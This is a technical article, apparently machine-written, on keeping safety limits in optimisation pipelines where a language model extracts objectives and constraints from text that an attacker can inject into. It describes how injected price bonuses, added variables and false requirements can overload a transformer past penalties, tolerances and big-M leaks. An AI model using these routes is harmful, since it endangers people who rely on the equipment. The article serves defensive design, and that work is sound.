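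The multiplier u can also help detect the injection. In this example, u equals c when the method finishes, so it is 40 on a normal day and 640 after the injection. Software that records u could flag the jump even though the load looks normal.

### Does updating beat tuning by hand?

In training neural networks, a common variant drops the squared term and changes the solution and the multiplier together in small steps. Each step moves the network's parameters so as to reduce the objective plus the multiplier times the constraint function, and moves the multiplier by

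new u = max(0, u + η·(g(x) − ε))

where g(x) is the constrained quantity, ε its limit and η a step size. The multiplier rises while the network breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weight is the special case η = 0.

Two experiments tested how hard each approach is to tune. The first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. The search for a suitable fixed weight used bisection. It started with one weight that was too low and one that was higher than necessary, then repeatedly tried a value between the closest too-low and too-high weights on a logarithmic scale.

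| Training run | Penalty weight | Connections active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven complete training runs, each with 150 passes over the data. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed only one run.

The seventh network violates the limit. The search stopped there because it accepted anything within one percentage point of 50%, and it had already rejected the sixth network, which met the limit but was sparser than necessary. That tolerance is reasonable for a memory budget, but a safety limit would need a test that rejects any violation. The sixth network's extra sparsity did no visible harm in this task, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run.

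The second experiment used the classifier with the 70% target, a linear model trained on 400 points. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights had brought it within a percentage point of the target. When Ramirez and colleagues reused those 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of them did. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly, or not at all, in the 10,000 steps available.

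In nearly all the successful runs, the multiplier settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring fixed weights 1 and 2.15. A designer doesn't know in advance where to add weights to the list, whereas a wide range of step sizes worked for the multiplier. Several of the successful runs finished slightly below 70%, the lowest at 69.93%, so a strict limit would still need a final check. Updating the multiplier added 5.2% to the training time in this experiment and 1.6% in the digit experiment.

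The method can need damping. On the cosine example, where no weighted sum gives the constrained solution, plain updates either oscillated or stopped at an end of the range. Damped updates, which are equivalent to an augmented Lagrangian method, found the solution at every limit tested.

Ramirez and colleagues write that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the constraint cannot be satisfied. *Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2014) describes the corresponding failure, in which the penalty keeps growing relative to the objective and the algorithm may settle at a point that violates the constraints.

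Multiplier updates therefore solve much of the tuning problem. If the run continues until the solution meets the limit, they find a suitable penalty weight for the given objective, even if an attacker has inflated that objective.

### The numerical ceiling

In practice, penalty weights cannot be raised indefinitely, because solvers calculate with limited precision. The *Multiple Objectives* page of Gurobi's manual advises against weights above 10⁶ when combining several objectives into one, because they can lead to very large coefficients and numerical difficulties. It also advises against weights below 10⁻⁶, because the solver may effectively ignore the terms they multiply.

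One problem with a very large penalty weight is that it magnifies errors within the feasibility tolerance, the small violation that a solver still accepts as satisfying a constraint. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁶. A linear model usually represents the transformer's excess load by an extra variable s, with s ≥ x − 100 and s ≥ 0, where x is the load in MW, and subtracts w·s from the objective, where w is the penalty weight. An error of 10⁻⁶ in s is normally harmless, but with w = 10¹² it changes the objective by 1,000,000, while the true revenue at 100 MW is only 4,000.

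Very large penalties also cause rounding errors. Solvers generally use double-precision numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹², neighbouring numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so adding a much smaller cost doesn't change the total. Near 10¹⁸ they are 128 apart, so even adding the 40 earned by a megawatt doesn't change it. A solution that breaks no limits has no penalty in its total and avoids this rounding error. But the solver also has to compare solutions that do break limits, and sometimes one penalised limit can't be met. Small real costs may then no longer affect which solution it chooses.

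*Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a second page of the Gurobi manual, discusses the objective M·f₁ + f₂, where a large M is meant to put f₁ first. According to this page, a large M makes it much harder to find solutions that pass the solver's optimality checks. It recommends either keeping M as small as possible or solving the objectives in order of priority.

The same page shows how badly a wide range of coefficients can affect a solver. The test takes a linear program with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables and randomly changes the units of the variables, which in theory makes no difference. Gurobi solved the original in 1,022 iterations. With factors of up to 10⁷, it took 16,200 iterations and warned of a constraint violation of 839,220 in the original units. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported that the model was infeasible or unbounded. The test changed units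 rather than penalty weights, but a huge weight also widens the range of coefficients.

The attacker has no such limit. Writing 10¹⁵ in a document takes no more effort than writing 600, and a double-precision number can be as large as about 10³⁰⁸. The engineers need enough precision for a good schedule every day, but the attacker may be happy to ruin it. The attacker can therefore overcome any weight the engineers can use, unless ordinary code caps the extracted coefficients. With the cap of 100 from the earlier example, a weight of 500 was already enough.

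### When penalties are the only option

Quantum annealers and related devices, known as Ising machines, accept no constraints. They search for low-energy states of many linked two-state elements, and their input is a quadratic function of variables that are 0 or 1, a format called quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO). *Quantum annealing applications, challenges and limitations for optimisation problems* (2024) explains that designers have to turn each constraint into a squared penalty, with extra variables to represent unused room under an upper limit. The paper describes the best penalty weight as the lowest one that still keeps the constraints satisfied.

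Large weights are a particular problem on quantum hardware, where the penalty becomes part of a physical energy scale. Alessandroni and colleagues showed that when the weight is large, the gap between the two lowest energies, as a fraction of the whole energy range, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to it. The time a quantum annealer needs grows with the inverse square of that gap, so a weight ten times larger can make a run a hundred times longer.

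They also compared their two formulas on ten small portfolio problems, using six qubits of a trapped-ion quantum computer. The formula based on a known feasible solution gave smaller weights and made the machine more than ten times as likely to return the best portfolio. With the sum-of-coefficients formula, the average quality was about the same as that of feasible portfolios picked at random.

Finding the smallest safe weight is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in general, and designers use bounds instead. To plan delivery routes, *GNN-Guided Graph Coarsening and Adaptive QUBO Penalties* (2026) calculates an upper bound B on the routing objective by multiplying the largest distance cost between two stops by the number of customers and by the weight on distance. The penalty is 15B for failing to visit each customer exactly once and 5B for missing a time window. The capacity penalty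 starts from 8B, with further adjustments.

If an attacker planted one false distance ten times larger than any real one, B and these penalties would also become ten times larger. The penalties would still outweigh the distances, but much less of the machine's precision would be left for the real distances. A false bonus for some delivery would be more dangerous, because B is calculated only from distances.

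Annealers are also approximate, so the same input can give different answers on different runs. *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp transition in tests on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer. Most answers broke the constraints below a certain weight, while most above it satisfied them but became steadily worse on the real objective as the weight increased. A simple bound gave weights of 10⁸ to 10¹⁰, several orders of magnitude above the transition. Designers often start from such an overestimate and keep halving it until too many answers break the constraints.

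The paper's method calculates a penalty weight to give a chosen probability of a feasible answer. The tests used targets of 25%, 50% and 75%. The Digital Annealer exceeded all three, while simulated annealing, a conventional random search, sometimes fell slightly short. A machine that exactly met the 75% target would still break a constraint in one answer out of four.

Adding a multiplier term can also help. Awai and colleagues tested it on a knapsack problem with 100 items and a capacity of 983. With a penalty alone, collecting ten feasible answers took 66 runs at a weight of 20, 43 at 40 and 31 at 60. With a multiplier term and a weight of only 5 or 10, the first ten runs all gave feasible answers. The time needed to find a feasible answer within 5% of the optimum fell to about a tenth.

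The algebra suggests that this happens because the multiplier term moves the lowest point of the penalty from a capacity of 983 to 963. This creates a safety margin, like starting the transformer's penalty at 99 MW, but a large enough injected term could use it up. On such a machine, ordinary code therefore has to check every answer against the original limit and discard those that break it.

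## What does a hard constraint guarantee, and on what conditions?

With the limit written as a hard constraint, the transformer model is

maximise c·x, subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 150 and x ≤ 100

The solver returns 100 MW at the true price of 40, and it still returns 100 MW when the injected bonus raises c to 640. A load of 150 MW would have a higher objective value, but it is infeasible. Raising c to 10¹⁵ still gives 100 MW.

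The general argument is short. Let F be the feasible set and J any objective, including whatever terms an attacker has added. An optimal solution is a point x* that meets two requirements:

- x* is in F
- J(x*) ≥ J(x) for every x in F

The first requirement doesn't involve J, so every optimal solution is in F, and therefore satisfies the limit, whatever J is. A point outside F may have a far higher value of J, but the second requirement compares x* only with points in F. Ramirez and colleagues similarly describe solutions that violate a constraint as inadmissible whatever their objective value.

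The proof also holds for nonconvex problems. The injected term 2x² made a penalty fail even with a weight above the multiplier, but the constrained solver still stops at 100 MW. The proof also covers solutions that aren't optimal. If the solver stops at a local optimum or runs out of time, the point it returns is still within the limit as long as that point is feasible.

Engineers who use a hard constraint don't need to know the limit's Lagrange multiplier, whereas with a penalty they have to choose a weight above it.

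### Can extracted constraints undo a trusted one?

In some pipelines the language model also writes constraints. Let E be the set of solutions that satisfy all of them. The solver then searches the overlap of F and E, so these constraints can remove solutions from the feasible set F but not add any.

The transformer model limits the load x to 100 MW. If hostile text adds x ≤ 200, the allowed loads don't change. If it adds x ≥ 90, the load must be between 90 and 100 MW. If it adds x ≥ 120, no load satisfies both constraints, which stops the schedule but doesn't overload the transformer.

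This argument holds only if the pipeline adds constraints without changing the existing ones. A limit stored as a variable's upper bound is easy to overwrite by accident, because most solver software keeps one upper bound per variable and replaces the old value when the bound is set again. If the engineers set the upper bound on x to 100 and generated code later sets it to 150, the limit of 100 is lost. Writing x ≤ 100 as a separate constraint avoids this accident, though generated code with full access to the model could still delete that constraint.

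### Conditions outside the proof

The proof is about a mathematical model, so whether x ≤ 100 protects the real transformer depends on whether several of the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

The limit and its data must come from outside the language model, and even then they can be wrong. If an equipment sheet gives the rating as 100,000 kW and the pipeline copies the number into an optimisation model that works in megawatts, the constraint becomes x ≤ 100,000, and the solver returns the physical maximum of 150 MW at the ordinary price of 40. An attacker who can edit the sheet could cause the same failure. A reader of the optimisation model can spot the error because, as Ramirez and colleagues note, a constraint level has the same units as the quantity it limits. An engineer can check a limit of 100 MW against the transformer's nameplate, but the nameplate has no figure for checking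 a penalty weight of 500.

The variables must also represent the quantities the limit was set for. A limit of 100 MW protects a transformer rated for 100 MVA only if the load draws no reactive power (power that loads the transformer without doing useful work). If real power is only 80% of apparent power, a load of 100 MW puts 125 MVA on the transformer. Similarly, if x is an hourly average, half an hour at 50 MW and half an hour at 150 MW satisfies the limit.

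An attacker can exploit this condition if the language model writes part of the program. Hostile text could make the language model create a new variable z for "delivered power", reward z in the objective, and send z to the equipment. The program would still contain the constraint x ≤ 100, and x would still satisfy it, while the transformer carried 150 MW. The engineers therefore have to control the code that links the variables to each other and the code that reads the answer.

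A hard constraint prevents a hazard only if it covers every route to that hazard. Suppose the transformer gets a second outgoing line with a load v of up to 50 MW, but the limit stays at x ≤ 100 instead of becoming x + v ≤ 100. If each megawatt on the new line normally loses 5, the solver leaves the line empty and the total stays at 100 MW. An injected bonus of 10 per megawatt turns that loss into a gain of 5, so the solver fills the second line and the total reaches 150 MW. Tests at normal prices would have missed the gap, because the second line stays empty at those prices.

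The last condition is that the software must use only answers with an accepted solver status. OSQP, a widely used solver for quadratic models, stops after 4,000 iterations by default, according to OSQP's *Solver settings*. If it stops there with x at 112 MW, a program that ignores the status will send 112 MW to the equipment. The weaker status "solved inaccurate" means that the answer passed the solver's tests only at tolerances ten times larger than the ones set, according to OSQP's *Status values and errors*.

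An attacker can also make the solver return an unusual status. If hostile text adds a reward for a variable with no upper limit, the objective can grow for ever and no optimal solution exists. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* warns that the status "unbounded" doesn't show whether the model has a feasible solution. The numbers returned may not be a solution either. JuMP's *Solutions*, from the manual of a modelling language that works with many solvers, shows an unbounded model for which the software returns a direction in which the objective improves without limit. In the transformer example, x can't grow for ever, so its component in that direction would be 0, and a program that didn't check the status would read this as an instruction to switch the transformer off.

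A solver can report the status "optimal" for a solution that slightly violates the original constraints. Many solvers rescale a model internally before solving it, and a solution may satisfy the rescaled constraints but not the original ones. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues* describes runs that end with an optimal status and an infeasible point, and notes that this can happen with any solver. JuMP has a function that lists how far a solution violates each original constraint, and Gurobi's *Quality Attributes* documents a similar figure for the largest violation. For a single limit, it is simpler to check x ≤ 100 directly, which is the acceptance test that a penalty loop needs.

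### Harm inside the feasible set

The constraint doesn't determine which feasible solution the solver returns. If hostile text changes c from 40 to −10, the optimal load is 0 MW, which satisfies the limit but cuts power to everyone supplied through the transformer.

An attacker who can write any objective can select any feasible load. For a chosen load p between 0 and 100, the objective −(x − p)² is highest at x = p. If the pipeline accepts only a price per megawatt, the attacker can reliably select only the two ends, 0 and 100. In either case the attacker can't reach 101. So it would help the engineers to check whether every point in the feasible set is acceptable, including points that no sensible objective would choose.

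Often more constraints are needed. If a hospital depends on the transformer for 30 MW, the engineers can add x ≥ 30. If hourly swings between 30 and 100 MW would damage equipment, they can limit the change from one hour to the next. Each added constraint also makes it more likely that on some day no solution will satisfy all of them.

Some harms are difficult to rule out with a hard constraint. Suppose supply exceeds demand and the true price for an hour is −20. If an attacker injects a positive price, the solver delivers 100 MW at a loss of 2,000. A constraint on losses would prevent this only if it used a price the attacker couldn't edit, and a pipeline that had such a price would have little need to extract one from text.

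### How much violation do tolerances allow?

Gurobi's feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is absolute, so it doesn't depend on the size of the numbers in the model. If x is in megawatts and its limit is 100 MW, the solver may return 100.000001 MW, which exceeds the limit by one watt.

Inflating the objective doesn't enlarge this allowance. The extra watt adds 0.00004 to the objective at c = 40 and a billion at c = 10¹⁵, but the violation is still one watt. A penalty worsens the objective for each megawatt of violation, whereas a tolerance limits the violation itself. Gurobi also doesn't try to use the allowance. According to its manual, "the solver will not explicitly search for such solutions".

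The effect of the tolerance depends on the units, however. If the transformer were part of a national model in terawatts, the limit would be 0.0001 and the same tolerance would equal 1 MW. Gurobi also treats any constraint coefficient smaller than 10⁻¹³ as zero, so a limit written on an extreme enough scale could disappear.

Small violations can also add up. JuMP's tutorial has an example with 8,192 variables that must all be at least zero, sum to 1 and satisfy some further constraints. The objective is to minimise the first variable, and the true minimum is about 0.848. At its default tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the solver SCS reported success with a value of about 0.00003. No constraint was off by more than about 0.00005, but 8,086 of the variables were slightly negative, and together these violations lowered the objective below its true minimum. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ fixed the answer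 and raised the number of iterations from 75 to 400.

The transformer's total should be limited directly. If the model instead limited each of 10,000 small feeders but not their sum, SCS's default tolerance would allow a total excess of up to 1 MW.

Large multipliers between variables have a similar effect. Gurobi's manual gives a chain of six constraints, each multiplying by 10, in which an accepted error of 10⁻⁶ at one end becomes an error of 1 at the other, though no single coefficient looks suspicious. In a nonlinear example in Gurobi's *Variables and Constraints and Objectives*, an intermediate error of 10⁻⁶ is multiplied by 100,000, so the accepted answer violates the original equation by almost 0.1. A safety limit should therefore apply to the quantity the equipment receives, in the equipment's units, not to an earlier variable from which the software calculates it.

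### When the tolerance depends on the rest of the model

Some solvers use relative tolerances, and these weaken the claim that an attacker can't affect a trusted limit. OSQP's *The solver* gives the rule. OSQP accepts an answer if no constraint is off by more than

ε_abs + ε_rel · (the largest constraint value anywhere in the model)

Both ε's are 0.001 by default. If the transformer's 100 MW is the largest value in the model, the allowance is about 0.1 MW, a hundred thousand times Gurobi's. Suppose the same model also controls a reservoir that holds up to 1,000,000 litres, and an injected reward for stored water makes the solver fill it. The largest value becomes 1,000,000, and the allowance rises to about 1,000, in whatever units each constraint uses. OSQP's solution will often be more accurate than its test requires, but the test would now accept 150 MW on the transformer. The injected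 objective term therefore weakens enforcement of the transformer's limit without changing the limit itself.

Extra constraints can do the same. *Feasibility and optimality*, in the documentation of HiGHS, a leading open-source solver, discusses redundant constraints with very large right-hand sides. PDLP, one of the solver's algorithms, measures total error relative to the size of all the right-hand sides. At the default tolerance of 10⁻⁷, a constraint such as "revenue must not exceed 10⁹" would allow a total error of about 100, even if revenue never comes near the limit. HiGHS therefore checks such answers again, counting only the constraints that actually restrict the solution, and may downgrade the status from "optimal" to "unknown". Software that accepts only "optimal" would then reject the answer. The simplex method in HiGHS uses absolute tolerances and doesn't have this problem.

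Very large or very small coefficients in extracted constraints can also make an optimisation model ill-conditioned, so that rounding errors grow during the calculation. Violations can then exceed the solver's tolerances, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*. Ordinary code can reject constraints with extreme coefficients before they reach the solver. JuMP's rule of thumb is to keep most values between 10⁻³ and 10⁶.

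A safety margin is the cheapest protection when the engineers know how large the error can be. With OSQP's allowance of 0.1 MW, they could write x ≤ 99.8. This gives up 0.2 MW, which is worth 8 an hour at the true price, or 0.2% of the revenue. With a relative tolerance, they would also have to cap the other quantities in the model or set ε_rel to zero, because otherwise the allowed error could exceed any fixed margin.

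### Leaks through big-M constraints

A big-M constraint uses a large constant to switch a condition on or off through a 0/1 variable. Unlike a big-M penalty, it isn't part of the objective. Suppose a repair crew needs the transformer disconnected for one hour of the day, and the solver chooses the hour. In each hour, y is 1 if the transformer is connected and 0 if it isn't, and the model includes

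x ≤ M·y

When y is 1, the constraint allows any load up to M, so the 100 MW limit applies instead. When y is 0, the load must be 0, which protects the crew.

Solvers can accept a value that isn't exactly 0 as 0, which weakens the guarantee. Gurobi counts a variable as whole if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. With M = 10⁶, y can be 0.0000099999, which counts as 0, while x reaches 9.999. The schedule then shows a disconnected transformer carrying almost 10 MW. If the equipment follows x, the crew is working on a live transformer. If the switch follows y, rounded to 0, the crew is safe, but the schedule includes power that can't flow.

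The largest possible leak is M times the integrality tolerance. Reducing M to 10³ would cut it to about 0.01 MW, while raising M to 10⁷ would let the full 100 MW through. *Big M and Integrality Tolerance* (2018), a blog post on operations research, describes a case in which M is 10¹⁰ and a closed warehouse ships 10,000 units.

An injected objective can't push the leak above that maximum, but it can make solutions with a leak score higher. In an hour with a negative true price, extra load doesn't improve the objective, so the leak stays at zero. But with c = 640, a leak of 9.999 MW adds about 6,400 to the objective, and a solver that finds such a solution will rank it above one without the leak. A test may therefore show no leak only because leaking didn't improve the objective at the test prices.

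Safety also depends on the constant M, which language models often choose badly. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for errors in optimisation models written by language models, treats a wrong big-M value in the code as a separate type of error. If M is too small, the constraint excludes legitimate solutions. With M = 60, for example, the transformer could never carry more than 60 MW. If M is too large, the solver may behave unstably. *AlphaOPT* (2025), which builds a library of modelling lessons for language models, includes one on deriving M from realistic bounds. If hostile text can reach the language model that would set M, the engineers should set it themselves, because an attacker could otherwise cause the leak by making M very large.

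### What it costs to close the leak

The table shows the largest load that could accompany a y that counts as 0, using Gurobi's default tolerances except where stated.

| Encoding | Largest leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| M = 10⁶ | 10 MW | No extra work |
| M = 10³ | 10 kW | Needs a reliable upper bound on the load |
| M = 100 | 1 kW | Needs a reliable upper bound on the load |
| M = 10⁶, integrality tolerance 10⁻⁹ | 1 kW | Possibly much longer runs |
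| Indicator constraint, not converted to big-M | About 10 W | Often slower |
| Round y to 0, fix it and solve again | About 1 W | A second run, which may find no solution |

The obvious first step is to tighten the bounds. The transformer may never carry more than 100 MW, so M = 100 excludes no permitted load, and according to Gurobi's manual, tighter bounds can also speed up the solver. But the bound has to stay valid, so if the operator later allows 120 MW in emergencies, someone must raise M as well.

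Tightening the tolerance instead is less attractive. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* sets a minimum of 10⁻⁹ and warns that very tight values may significantly increase running time. The 2018 blog post adds that CPLEX, another commercial solver, accepts a tolerance of zero, but may then return a worse solution or report that a feasible model is infeasible. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes a setting that makes the solver seek solutions that stay nearly feasible after rounding. The setting slows the solver modestly and makes leaks rarer and smaller, but doesn't rule them out.

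An indicator constraint states the condition directly, as "if y = 0, then x = 0", without an M. Gurobi first turns it into a special-ordered set, which allows at most one variable in a list to be non-zero. Values below 10⁻⁵ count as zero there too, which is where the 10 W comes from. If Gurobi can find a reasonably small M, it may then convert the set into a big-M constraint, which is faster but brings back a small leak. Engineers can limit the M it uses, or set the relevant parameter to 0 to prevent the conversion.

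In *Why is using Indicator Constraints in Gurobi significantly slower*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, Yuan found that big-M constraints with values of M from 1,000 to 100,000 gave the same objective value as indicator constraints, but much faster. A respondent said one likely reason is that M also gives the solver an upper bound on a variable, which an indicator constraint doesn't. Good bounds on the variables help to reduce the difference in speed. The respondent also cautioned that a fair comparison needs several runs with different random seeds.

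AIMMS's *Indicator Constraints* advises that indicator constraints are generally not worthwhile when a big-M formulation shows no unwanted side effects. This is sensible when the objective changes little from day to day, but with an extracted objective, the side effects may not appear until an attack.

For models that need exact whole numbers, JuMP suggests rounding and solving again. Once ordinary code has fixed y at 0, the constraint becomes x ≤ 0 whatever M is, and the only remaining error is the feasibility tolerance of one watt. A safety margin can't replace any of these methods here, because the load in the outage hour should be exactly 0 and can't go lower.

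Some solvers can also remove the tolerances. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced an exact mode in the open-source solver SCIP, for linear models with whole-number variables and rational data. In this mode y must be exactly 0, so there is no leak even with M = 10⁶. Exact arithmetic is slow, so SCIP replaces much of it with ordinary arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) proposed the same kind of rounding for software that proves properties of neural networks, where attackers can exploit rounding errors. It also pointed out that an exact proof is valid only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic. The transformer has the same difficulty, because its meters and controls are nowhere near accurate to one watt. An ordinary solver with absolute tolerances and a small margin is precise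 enough for the 100 MW limit. For the repair crew, having a switch that follows y matters more than getting the last few digits of x right.

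## When does a strict priority order work better than a constraint?

If a hard constraint conflicts with another condition in the model, no solution exists. With a lexicographic priority, the solver finds the smallest violation possible instead, and only then considers the extracted objective. For the transformer, this takes three steps:

1. Over all loads x that the other constraints allow, minimise the excess, max(0, x − 100). Call the smallest value v*.
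2. Add the constraint max(0, x − 100) ≤ v*.
3. Maximise the extracted objective.

FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions* describes the same procedure for any ranked list of goals. After the solver finds the best value for one goal, a constraint keeps that goal within a chosen deviation of that value while the solver works on the next.

The extracted objective first appears in step 3, after v* is fixed. Step 3 can only return a load with an excess of at most v*, and no permitted load has a smaller excess. The excess is therefore exactly v* for every objective, including one to which an attacker has added terms. This is the earlier argument for hard constraints, applied to the set of solutions with the smallest violation.

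On an ordinary day some load satisfies the limit, so v* is 0 and the constraint in step 2 becomes x ≤ 100. The solver then returns the same load as it would with a hard constraint.

### When a trusted requirement conflicts with the limit

Suppose a neighbouring line fails, and the engineers' own code requires the transformer to carry at least 120 MW to keep a district supplied. If x ≤ 100 is a hard constraint, the model is infeasible, and the operator needs another way to get a schedule.

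The penalty version with w = 500 has a solution, but it depends on the price. At c = 40, the solver returns 120 MW, which is the 20 MW overload the emergency requires. At c = 640, the injected bonus again outweighs the penalty, and the solver returns 150 MW, an overload of 50 MW.

With the priority order, v* is 20. Only a load of 120 MW satisfies both x ≥ 120 and an excess of at most 20, so the solver returns 120 MW for every c, including negative values.

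This improves on a hard constraint only if a small violation does less harm than having no schedule. That is plausible for a transformer, which can run somewhat above its rating for a while. It isn't true for the repair crew in the earlier example, who need a load of exactly 0. If a model can't achieve that, the software should not produce a schedule.

The engineers also have to decide which requirement takes priority. Here the 120 MW requirement is a hard constraint, so it takes precedence over the transformer limit. If they would rather leave some demand unmet than overload the transformer, they can minimise the excess over the limit first and the shortfall below 120 MW second. The solver then returns 100 MW, 20 MW short of the requirement.

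### What an extracted requirement can do

The proof covers changes to the objective but not new constraints. If hostile text makes the language model add x ≥ 140 as a binding requirement, the smallest possible excess rises to 40 MW, so step 1 finds v* = 40 and the solver returns 140 MW. In this respect the priority order is weaker than a hard constraint, which would have made the model infeasible and left the transformer within its rating.

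The remedy is to rank extracted requirements below the limit:

1. Minimise the excess, using only the trusted constraints.
2. Keep the excess at that minimum, and minimise the total violation of the extracted requirements.
3. Keep both at their minimum, and maximise the extracted objective.

The first step now contains nothing from text, so v* depends only on what the engineers wrote. In the emergency, v* is 20 again, the solver returns 120 MW, and the false requirement falls 20 MW short. On an ordinary day the same injection would give 100 MW. The table shows the load in megawatts during the emergency.

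| Encoding of the limit | c = 40 | c = 640 | c = 640, with x ≥ 140 injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | No solution | No solution | No solution |
| Penalty, w = 500 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Priority order, extracted requirements binding | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| Priority order, extracted requirements below the limit | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The ranking also prevents an attacker from stopping the schedule with an impossible requirement. An injected x ≥ 200 exceeds what the transformer can physically carry, so it would make any of these models infeasible as a binding constraint. Ranked below the limit, it only produces a large shortfall. The attacker can still influence the load within the limit, for instance by injecting x ≤ 10 on an ordinary day. The limit also takes priority over legitimate requirements from text, so any requirement that should override it has to be in the trusted code.

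### When several limits share the top level

If several limits share the top priority, minimising their total violation may leave many solutions tied, and the extracted objective then determines which one is selected. Suppose two transformers, each rated at 100 MW, must together carry 240 MW. The smallest possible total excess is 40 MW, and loads of 120 and 120 MW or 140 and 100 MW both achieve it. An attacker who adds a reward for load on the first transformer would put 140 MW on it without increasing the total violation.

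Minimising the largest excess first would give 120 MW on each transformer. With more transformers, the solver should then minimise the second-largest excess, and so on. Otherwise, one unavoidable large overload would allow equally large overloads elsewhere.

*Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) studies the mirror image of this problem, in which the smallest component of a vector should be as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Solving one level at a time gives the right answer if each solve is exact, but approximate solves can give a result far from it, however small their errors. The paper proves that this can't happen when the possible vectors form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, though it can for other convex sets. Linear models with bounded variables produce convex polytopes.

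### How real solvers weaken the order

Solvers with built-in priorities let later objectives worsen earlier ones slightly, by an amount that depends on the solver and on whether the model has integer variables.

For models with whole-number variables, a solver usually stops once its best solution is close enough to a proven bound. The remaining difference is the optimality gap. When the first objective is a violation to be minimised, Gurobi accepts later solutions up to a base value, which is the largest of

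- the best value found
- the proven lower bound + the relative gap setting × the best value found
- the proven lower bound + the absolute gap setting

Suppose the solver has proved that the smallest possible excess is 20 MW. With a relative gap setting of 0.0001, the base value is 20 + 20 × 0.0001 = 20.002. Any positive price makes 120.002 MW the best load, 2 kW above the minimum. Gurobi then adds a separate tolerance, which engineers can set for each objective. According to Gurobi's *Multi-objective Attributes*, the default absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁶ and the default relative tolerance is 0.

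An inflated price can't enlarge this allowance, and the relative part of it is 0 when the minimum violation is 0. But in a large grid with unavoidable violations, the allowance grows with their total, and an attacker may be able to concentrate the allowance on one piece of equipment.

Setting the separate tolerances close to zero doesn't remove the gap allowance. In *Multi-objective optimization*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, a user set both tolerances to 10⁻¹⁰, but the first objective still worsened by about 0.1% during the second pass, from 2021.126 to 2023.342. Reducing the gap setting from 0.5% to 0.001% reduced the loss.

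A time limit can cause a much larger leak. Suppose the first pass stops when its best schedule has an excess of 35 MW and the solver has proved only that at least 20 MW is unavoidable. The base value is then 35 MW, so an injected bonus can lead the second pass to choose a schedule with an excess of up to 35 MW, even if it also finds schedules with an excess of 20 MW. Gurobi reports the status, value and bound of each pass separately, so software can detect this and should reject the result unless the first pass finished with a small enough gap.

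### Linear models give no direct bound

In purely linear models, Gurobi instead preserves the first objective by fixing variables. After the first pass, each variable at one of its bounds has a reduced cost, the rate at which the objective would worsen if the variable moved away from that bound. Gurobi fixes the variables whose reduced cost exceeds the absolute tolerance, so later passes can change only the others. This avoids adding a constraint at each level. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) traces the method to a 1984 sketch by Akgül.

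The tolerance therefore doesn't measure how much the first objective may worsen, and Gurobi's manual warns that no such figure can be worked out from it. Luiz, in *Apparent bug using degradation in hierarchical multi objectives*, another forum thread, gives a small example with two variables between 0 and 50:

first minimise x + y, then minimise x, subject to 2x + y ≥ 10

The first pass gave x = 5 and y = 0, where the first objective is 5. Luiz had set the tolerance to 1, so he expected the second pass to stop at x = 4 and y = 2, where the first objective is 6. Instead, Gurobi returned x = 0 and y = 10, where the first objective is 10. The reduced cost of y was 0.5, which is below the tolerance, so Gurobi fixed no variables and the first objective did not limit the second pass. With a tolerance of 0, Gurobi would have fixed y at 0.

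At the default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the transformer model should work as intended on an ordinary day. The variable s, which measures the excess load, ends the first pass at 0 with a reduced cost of 1, so Gurobi fixes it there and the load can't exceed 100 MW. But if the engineers expressed the first objective in terawatts and left the variables in megawatts, the reduced cost would be only 10⁻⁶. That doesn't exceed the tolerance, so Gurobi wouldn't fix s, and a later pass could load the transformer to 150 MW.

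CPLEX, IBM's solver, also treats linear models differently from models with whole-number variables. For models with whole-number variables, IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems* describes a constraint on each earlier objective that allows no deviation by default. For linear models, CPLEX instead fixes variables based on their reduced costs, which is typically faster, and ignores the relative tolerance.

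Adding a dummy 0/1 variable makes Gurobi use its method for whole-number models, which would give Luiz the expected answer, but larger models may take much longer. For a single safety limit, running two ordinary solves is simpler. Trusted code finds v*, checks that the first solve finished, and adds x ≤ 100 + v* to the second model, with a tiny margin for rounding. The remaining leak is that margin plus the feasibility tolerance.

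Separate solves also avoid two configuration errors. Gurobi gives every objective a priority of 0 and a weight of 1 unless the code sets them, and it adds together objectives of equal priority. If the engineers forget to set the priorities, the limit becomes a penalty with a weight of 1, and the transformer goes to 150 MW at the ordinary price of 40. Gurobi also applies the loosest tolerance among objectives of equal priority to all of them, so even a correctly ranked limit should have its own priority level.

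Upgrades can change these settings as well. The *GUROBI Changelog* from AMPL, which makes a modelling language, notes in October 2026 that Gurobi 14 has a new default for how each pass inherits parameters. Engineers who upgrade should check that the first pass still uses the gap and time limit they intended.

### When one weighted sum gives the same answer

Designers often replace the priority order with a weighted sum because a single solve would take less computation. *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) examines how the two are related. In linear models, a sufficiently large weight always reproduces the priority order. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) gives a formula for such a weight.

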